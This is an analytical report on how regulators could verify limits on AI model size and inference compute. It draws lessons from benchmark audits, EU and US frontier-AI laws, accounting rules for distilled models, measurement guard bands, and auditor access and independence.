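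1. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects to the system remotely. If that is impossible, the company shares its screen and types the commands that the auditor requests.
2. The auditor compares the processors, memory, AI chips and software versions with the company's declaration.
3. The auditor chooses some of the tests, at random if desired, and the company runs them again. The new speeds should be within 2 percent of the submitted ones, and the accuracy still has to meet the target.
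4. The auditor asks which precision the system uses and how the company quantized the model, and may inspect the code.

The whole audit takes at least four hours and sometimes several days.

Jiang also describes a way to check whether the software returns stored answers. The company makes a small change to the model, for example by removing a layer, and runs the test again. The answers should get much worse while the speed stays about the same. If the accuracy remains high, the software is not using the model to produce the answers. A regulator could use the same method to check that a demonstration runs the certified weights.

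Remote access is the weak point of these audits, because an auditor watching a shared screen cannot confirm which machine produces the output, and nobody inspects the building. Remote auditing is probably adequate for a benchmark whose entrants mostly want to sell the hardware they are testing and must show that customers can buy it, but it would not be adequate if a company were trying to hide a larger model.

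The 2 percent tolerance makes sense for speed, which varies from run to run, but not for a size limit. With a 40 GB limit, it would allow a 40.8 GB file, even though anyone can count the bytes exactly. A regulator that limits energy or the rate of computation needs a tolerance, and has to decide in advance whether a company passes if its measurement is 1 percent over the limit.

### The Resilient AI Challenge

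The governments of France and India, UNESCO and the Sustainable AI Coalition launched the *Resilient AI Challenge* in February 2026 to encourage model compression. The coalition's page for the contest lists three categories, each with its own base model: Mistral's Voxtral Realtime for transcribing speech, Google's Gemma 4 for describing images, and Sarvam-30B for text. Entrants compressed the base model, and the winner was the version that used the least energy while passing a quality test.

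According to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *FAQ SHEET*, the quality threshold was 80 percent, presumably of the base model's score, which is far more lenient than MLPerf's 99 percent. On the mathematics test that von Rad and colleagues used, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B would pass at 80 percent but fail at 99 percent, and the two Minitron models would fail at either threshold.

The organizers disclosed the types of task but not the benchmarks, so entrants could not tune their models to the questions as easily as in Parameter Golf. They used the same benchmarks in both rounds and published a leaderboard after the first, which gave entrants some feedback.

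The organizers ran every model themselves, using one A100 chip for text and one smaller L4 chip for the other categories. They measured energy for the whole set of questions instead of per token. Suppose one model uses 1.0 joule per token and writes 500 tokens, while another uses 0.8 joules per token and writes 800. The second uses less energy per token but more in total, 640 joules compared with 500. Measuring the total therefore discourages long-winded answers, whereas a limit on file size or on operations per token does not. The organizers also limited the time for each answer to roughly what the base model needed.

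Entrants could quantize the model, reduce the number of experts it uses for each token, or change its structure in other ways if they justified the changes. The base model had to remain the main model that produced the answers, and entrants could use distillation only with the base model as the student. These rules prevented them from submitting a different, smaller model. The organizers seem to have relied on each team's written explanation to enforce them, since the published procedure does not include repeating the compression.

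PEReN, France's centre of expertise for digital platform regulation, led the evaluation, which makes this the closest of the three schemes to a government audit. The practical difficulties were mundane. After the first round, the evaluators asked entrants to remove settings that only worked on their own machines, record the exact versions of their software, and submit early enough to leave time for debugging. A regulator that runs submitted models will need similar rules, or its staff will spend much of their time getting the models to run.

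The organizers announced the winners in Geneva on July 8, 2026. A team from India's Military College of Telecommunication Engineering won the speech category, LiteMind from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Forestry University won the image category, and a team from the French consultancy Wavestone won the text category. The official results page gives no energy figures for the winners and no scores for the quality test they had to pass, but entrants had to release their compressed models openly, so others can run their own tests.

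The Sustainable AI Coalition's *TERMS RESILIENT AI CHALLENGE* allows a team to call itself the winner of its category, but not to claim that an organizer certified or approved its model or to use the win as evidence of the model's accuracy or performance. The evaluation does not cover legal compliance, security or harmful outputs. MLCommons also restricts how companies advertise their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* prohibit comparisons between MLPerf results and other results, and require companies to identify differences such as whether MLCommons has verified a result.

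The challenge's documents also contradict each other. The terms describe a test on a single task with a minimum energy efficiency, while the FAQ describes a set of benchmarks with no energy baseline. Entrants in a free contest can tolerate this, but a company facing a fine would challenge it in court.

### What carries over to regulation

In Parameter Golf and the Resilient AI Challenge, the organizers scored the same file that they inspected. An entrant with a secret 140 GB model would have gained nothing, because only the submitted file could win. But a company under a legal size limit could profit from such a model by serving it to customers. MLPerf entrants run the tests on their own systems, which is why MLPerf has the most rules against switching versions between tests.

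Regulators could directly adopt a rule that all measurements must come from the same version. EEMBC, an industry group that benchmarks small devices, requires entrants to use the same firmware for their energy, speed and accuracy tests. For a compressed model, the auditor could measure size, quality and inference compute on files with the same hashes. Otherwise a company could submit a 2-bit version for the size test and a 4-bit version for the quality test.

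Contest organizers can also limit their checks to the top entries. OpenAI only had to reproduce submissions that claimed a record, because an invalid entry in the middle of the rankings harmed nobody. Regulators cannot rely on scores to choose which models to check, because a model with mediocre scores can still exceed a cap, and a company that wants to avoid attention has no reason to advertise good scores. They therefore have to check some models at random, in addition to those their triage software flags.

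Participation in all three schemes is voluntary. MLPerf entrants can withdraw their results near the end of the review, after seeing their competitors' objections, and the worst penalty in Parameter Golf was disqualification. A regulator would want to know about the withdrawn results. It would also need legal powers to demand files and enter buildings, since a company that expects to fail has no reason to volunteer.

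Review by competitors would be hard to apply to private models. MLPerf entrants can show each other their work because everyone in the closed division uses the same public models, so a reviewer learns a rival's engineering tricks but not its weights. A developer of a private model would risk much more, and its competitors might object just to delay it. Competitors could still help write the counting rules and look for loopholes in them before they take effect.

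Parameter Golf used a known text, which let anyone check a score but also allowed leaks. The Resilient AI Challenge kept its benchmarks secret, so outsiders could not verify the ranking. As a compromise, a regulator could keep each set of questions secret until the audit is over, then publish it with the results and write a new set for the next round. This costs more, but it gives companies less chance to prepare for the questions and lets others repeat the test.

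MLCommons has begun to test served models as well as systems that entrants set up for a benchmark. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* describes MLPerf Endpoints, which measures a service through the interface customers use and combines speed with quality targets. Five companies submitted results for the first demonstration in March 2026. According to MLCommons (2026), the results cover models such as GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1, and companies can submit new results continuously rather than in rounds. Repeated measurements would make it harder to tune a service for one test day and change it afterwards, although they would miss the same things as any other outside test.

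## The evidence a regulator needs

Unlike contest organizers, who can write a size limit and the rules for checking it together, a regulator has to start from existing law. The measure in that law is the computation used to train a model, and it serves mostly to determine which companies must publish, test and report.

### What current laws measure

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, but it gives no figure for that number.

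A recital of the Act also refers to size, and suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into an indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which the Commission considers typical for a model of that size. But the criterion doesn't correspond to any particular size. At six operations per parameter per training token, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion after 1.7 trillion. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

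California, New York and Illinois all regulate "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year.

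An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework and makes the required disclosures, which will not establish whether a model is within a limit. The developer itself counts the operations that determine whether the act applies, so a company that wrongly put all its models below 10^26 operations would never hire an auditor.

None of these thresholds depends on how much computation a model uses after release. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closest. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if "executed with increased computational resources". The 2026 replacement does not include this in its list of required topics.

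This omission matters more now than when legislators chose training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that reasoning at the time of use has weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before release. They also advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26, but that threshold would now miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

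### Checking a declared amount of training compute

Erben and colleagues would require developers to estimate training compute in two ways. Suppose a developer reports that 2,000 H100 chips ran for 60 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is about 10^15 operations per second. The hardware estimate is

2,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer also reports a model with 50 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 = 3.6 × 10^24 operations. This is close enough to the estimate based on chip time. If the developer had declared only six trillion tokens, the second estimate would be 1.8 × 10^24, and an auditor would ask the developer to account for more than half of the chip time.

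Across 23 models, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean, which for a gap of that size is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate. Comparing the estimates can expose an inconsistent declaration, but not an undeclared run. For undeclared runs, they suggest a register of large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that some of these measures may need new legal powers.

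A regulator would also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Distilled models would often trigger this check, because a good teacher improves a student without adding much to the student's own training compute. The check could therefore help the regulator find teachers that developers had not declared.

### The legal status of a compressed copy

The definitions in these laws don't mention quantization or pruning, so the status of a compressed copy depends on more general wording. Erben and colleagues exclude quantization after training from cumulative compute, but the earlier training still counts. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in 16-bit and 4-bit versions, that compute counts toward both, and the EU's presumption should apply to both.

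If another company makes the copy, the European Commission says that company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which in this example is 10^25 FLOP. The quantization-aware training that Counathe and colleagues did in five hours took about a millionth of that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the one-third figure as a presumption. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a 2-bit copy with damaged safety behaviour might qualify as a new model. But its maker has little reason to look for such damage if it can rely on the presumption.

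The American state laws leave a similar gap. Illinois and New York define a frontier developer as someone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A company that only rounds the weights of a downloaded model hasn't trained anything, so it has none of a developer's duties, even though its copy could still be a frontier model.

For a distilled model, which training compute counts seems to depend on how the student's training starts. Nvidia's Minitron models began as pruned copies of their teacher. That looks like a "material modification" of an existing model, so the original training would count. If a developer starts from random weights and trains on the teacher's outputs, then under the literal text, only the new training seems to count. Two students of equal size and similar ability could therefore have different legal status.

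New York's original act addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the student's final training run cost more than $5 million. The clause defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could argue that it did not cover a clearly weaker student. It also did not cover models distilled from those students. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole article, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the distillation clause is gone.

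The California Legislature recognized that a threshold for the largest training runs might not be enough. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. This finding could clearly apply to distilled models.

### How much of the teacher to count

The training compute attributed to a student can change by a factor of more than 40 depending on whether the accounting rule includes the teacher's training. For example, a teacher with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 60 trillion tokens, takes 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A student with 30 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher also calculates its probabilities for every token of the student's training text, that adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

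| Rule | What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of the state laws | The student's own training | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Also the teacher's inference | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, teacher downloaded free from another developer | Also the teacher's inference | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own teacher | Also the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^26 |
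| Keep the Future Human | Also the teacher's training, whoever did it | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The student model is below the EU threshold under the first rule and above it under all the others. Under the last two rules, it would also count as a frontier model under the American threshold of 10^26. It stays below Aguirre's cap of 10^27 under every rule.

Erben and colleagues count the teacher's inference when the teacher produces probabilities for the student to imitate, but not when it writes ordinary text, because other developers could reuse the text. This further distinction seems hard to defend, because writing 15 trillion tokens would take the teacher just as much computation. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count.

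Their main argument against counting the teacher's training is that nobody can say how much of it reaches the student. A weak student of a strong teacher would get the same large total as a strong student. Casper and colleagues are more concerned about evasion. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of the model it had distilled from. They exempt resources that a developer obtains free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace how those were made. They suggest withdrawing the exemption if the same developer released the resource recently, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish its own half-finished model and then continue developing it without counting the resources already used.

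The rule proposed by Casper and colleagues seems the most workable for a threshold that triggers reporting, because it covers the records a developer has. Aguirre's rule fits a hard cap better, because a cap that ignored outside teacher models would give developers a reason to use them. But an auditor could apply this rule only if the teachers' developers also kept records.

The rules also differ on discarded attempts. If a developer trains ten compressed versions of a model and releases the best one, Casper and colleagues would count all ten, while Erben and colleagues would count only the released one. *Keep the Future Human* leaves out attempts that a human decided to discard, but this exemption apparently wouldn't apply if software made the selection.

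### The evidence file

A regulator enforcing a cap on size or inference compute would need a nine-part file of evidence for each certified model. Each part leaves some questions unanswered.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Who checks it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit and unit | Regulator | Auditor, before measuring anything | That the limit restricts the intended risk |
| Identity of the artifact | Developer: all files and their hashes | Auditor recomputes sizes and hashes and runs the model offline | That customers get these files |
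| Counting method | Developer: itemized calculation | Auditor repeats it from the file and a test run | Work in parts that nobody listed |
| Compression record | Whoever compressed the model | Independent rebuilder | That the source model was sound |
| Tests on the deployed version | Auditor: questions; developer: model and settings | Auditor, with a second laboratory for disputed results | Behaviour that the tests did not reach |
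| Proof of what the service runs | Provider: committed logs, cryptographic proofs or attestations | Auditor, who also sends requests as a customer | What undeclared runs did |
| Usage records | Provider: signed token counts and a list of chips | Auditor compares them with the chips' capacity | Work smaller than the margin of error |
| Uncertainty | Auditor: repeated measurements and known sources of error | Regulator | Errors common to all the measurements |
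| Changes since the audit | Provider | Auditor, on unannounced dates | Changes made and reversed between visits |

Not every certificate needs all nine. For a downloadable model under a byte limit, the first three are nearly sufficient.

Every part of the evidence that concerns the model should include the files' hashes, so that the regulator can state exactly what the evidence supports. A certificate might read: "The files with these hashes total 35.0 × 10^9 bytes, against a limit of 40 × 10^9. In March 2027 the provider used them for at least 99 percent of its declared answers, with 95 percent confidence. The audit did not cover undeclared use." A certificate that only called the service compliant would leave out the exclusion of undeclared use, which for some regulators is the most important part.

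The method for counting compute needs the most care, because a convention that is harmless under a reporting threshold can let providers exceed a cap. Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of training compute. This is sensible when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. If a cap on inference compute had the same exemption, a provider could report exactly the permitted amount while using almost 1.25 times as much.

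Their suggestion for BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights, would be worse. They propose lowering the usual count of six operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. They get this figure by dividing six by the ratio of the energy used for a conventional multiplication and addition (7.66 picojoules) to the energy used for BitNet's (0.20). But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. Low-precision training also usually calculates corrections to the weights at high precision, so even the energy saving is unlikely to be that large during training. A regulator who wants to limit energy should measure it directly instead of adjusting the operation count.

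### Aviation's rule for converted models

Aviation regulators already ask for evidence about a model after its conversion. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for companies that want approval for machine-learning software in aircraft. It distinguishes the trained model, which exists on the developer's computers, from the inference model, which runs on the equipment in the aircraft. Between the two, the applicant has to:

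1. identify every conversion and optimization step, with its tools and assumptions;
2. show that none of these steps has harmed the properties established for the trained model;
3. assess how differences between the development computer and the target hardware could affect behaviour;
4. evaluate the inference model itself on the test data.

Quantization and pruning are optimization steps of this kind, so EASA's approach supports Ferrara's argument that developers should evaluate the version they ship. It also puts the burden of proof on the company that did the conversion. An AI regulator could adopt the four steps almost unchanged.

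The precedent is weaker in two respects. An aircraft component has a narrow task, such as recognizing a runway, and the applicant must define the conditions in which it will operate. Test data can cover those conditions reasonably well, but no test set can cover everything that people ask a language model. The guidance also covers only models that stay frozen after approval. It therefore excludes systems that keep learning in use, like the Parameter Golf entries that trained during evaluation, and fits poorly with a service whose operator can replace the model in minutes.

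### Guard bands

An auditor can count bytes exactly, but measurements of energy, peak memory or total computation vary. If the limit is 100 and the reading is 99, the true value may well be over the limit. Testing laboratories deal with this by setting the acceptance line below the limit, and the gap between them is called a guard band. For measurement errors that follow a normal distribution, the usual one-sided 95 percent rule is

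highest acceptable reading = limit − 1.645 × standard uncertainty

where the standard uncertainty is the typical size of the error, expressed as a standard deviation. With a limit of 100 and a standard uncertainty of 2, the auditor accepts readings up to 100 − 3.29, or about 96.7. The table gives the probability that a system passes.

| True value | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 102 | 0.4% |
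| 100 | 5% |
| 98 | 26% |
| 96.7 | 50% |
| 95 | 80% |
| 93.4 | 95% |

The rule protects the public, but an honest developer who wants to be 95 percent sure of passing has to aim for 93.4, nearly 7 percent below the limit. MLPerf's 2 percent tolerance instead gives the entrant the benefit of the doubt. For penalties, the regulator should put the guard band above the limit and fine a company only if the reading exceeds 103.3. If the reading is between 96.7 and 103.3, the company gets neither a certificate nor a fine, and the auditor should measure more precisely.

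Averaging four independent readings would halve the random error. If all the uncertainty were random, the acceptance line would rise to 98.4. Averaging does not correct errors from a badly calibrated meter or a wrong assumption about the chips' utilization. Companies must also report every reading. A system exactly at the limit passes a single test 5 percent of the time, but a company that could repeat the test ten times and submit the best result would pass about 40 percent of the time.

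When a quantity is uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed amount, the auditor has to divide the limit instead of subtracting from it. If a regulator took the factor of 1.18 from the two estimates of training compute as one standard uncertainty, the acceptance line would be the limit divided by 1.18^1.645, or about 1.31. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could declare at most 7.6 × 10^24. A guard band this wide gives developers a reason to keep better records, which would reduce the uncertainty and let them use more of the limit.

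### When a certificate lapses

Current laws require new disclosures after large changes to a model. In New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts. The EU's one-third rule is more precise but unsuitable for certificates, because rounding a model from 16 bits to 4 takes almost no computation yet replaces nearly every number in the file.

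A changed hash is a better trigger, provided that it leads only to the checks that the change makes necessary.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Weights, number format or adapters | Size, behaviour, compute per answer |
| Tokenizer or chat template | Size, behaviour, number of tokens per answer |
| Draft model | Size, peak memory, compute per answer |
| Reasoning effort or number of samples | Behaviour, compute per answer |
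| Maximum text length or number of users | Peak memory, total compute |
| Serving software or type of chip | Peak memory, energy, reference runs for replay |
| Outside tools or databases | Contents of the artifact, behaviour |

Several of these changes leave the weights untouched, so the settings file needs a hash too. Providers update their services too often for a full audit each time to be practical. But software can recompute a file's size in minutes, and the auditor can reserve the time-consuming tests for new weights and for settings that let the model do more.

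Certificates should also expire. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds twice a year. If a regulator lowers a cap because small models have improved, it will have to decide what happens to models certified under the old one. A provider can replace a model it hosts with a smaller version, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Access, independence and cost

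The Illinois General Assembly has written the most detailed rules so far on who may audit an AI developer. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the method, the evidence reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the staff.

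These rules prevent obvious corruption, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so a firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead appoint the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers. Cooley reports that large frontier developers in New York will pay a fee towards the regulator's expenses. Using a public body, as the Resilient AI Challenge did with PEReN, would also avoid the problem, although a government may struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer the same experts.

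Access is the harder issue. Illinois auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, unredacted, but the developer may require them to work on its premises, restrict their note-taking, and forbid them to copy or remove anything. Those restrictions are reasonable for weights that could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. But if applied strictly, they would prevent later checks, because an auditor who keeps no records cannot show that the model in use next month is the one they audited. A regulator should guarantee the auditor's right to keep file hashes, tensor dimensions, random seeds and measurement results. Nobody could reconstruct the weights from these records, though the dimensions may reveal design choices and should stay confidential. If a developer refuses all access to the weights, a cryptographic proof could establish the dimensions instead.

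The regulator also needs access to unredacted figures. Illinois developers must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days, and the copy that officials can request may also be redacted. Officials may be able to judge a safety framework from such a copy, but they could not verify a size certificate if the parameter count were redacted. Under the act, the auditor also assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", a standard that suits written procedures better than a limit in bytes.

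The cost of audits would burden small developers most. Illinois exempts them by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which makes sense for a law about frontier models. That exemption would suit a size cap less well, because a small company can make or serve a compressed model that exceeds the cap. If small companies were exempt from the cap, a large developer could also easily evade it by having a small partner serve the oversized model.

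It would be better to exempt small companies from the expensive evidence. *Keep the Future Human* proposes something similar for legal liability, where developers whose computation is at most a tenth of the caps need only supply credible estimates of it. Under a byte limit, a small company could submit its files for an automatic check of size and hashes, and the regulator could audit a random sample of such companies in full at public expense. Only providers with enough chips to hide a significant amount of work would have to supply replay logs and undergo data-centre inspections.

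Penalties have to be large enough to make the evidence worth supplying. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and a provider could easily earn more than that by secretly serving a better model than its certificate allows.
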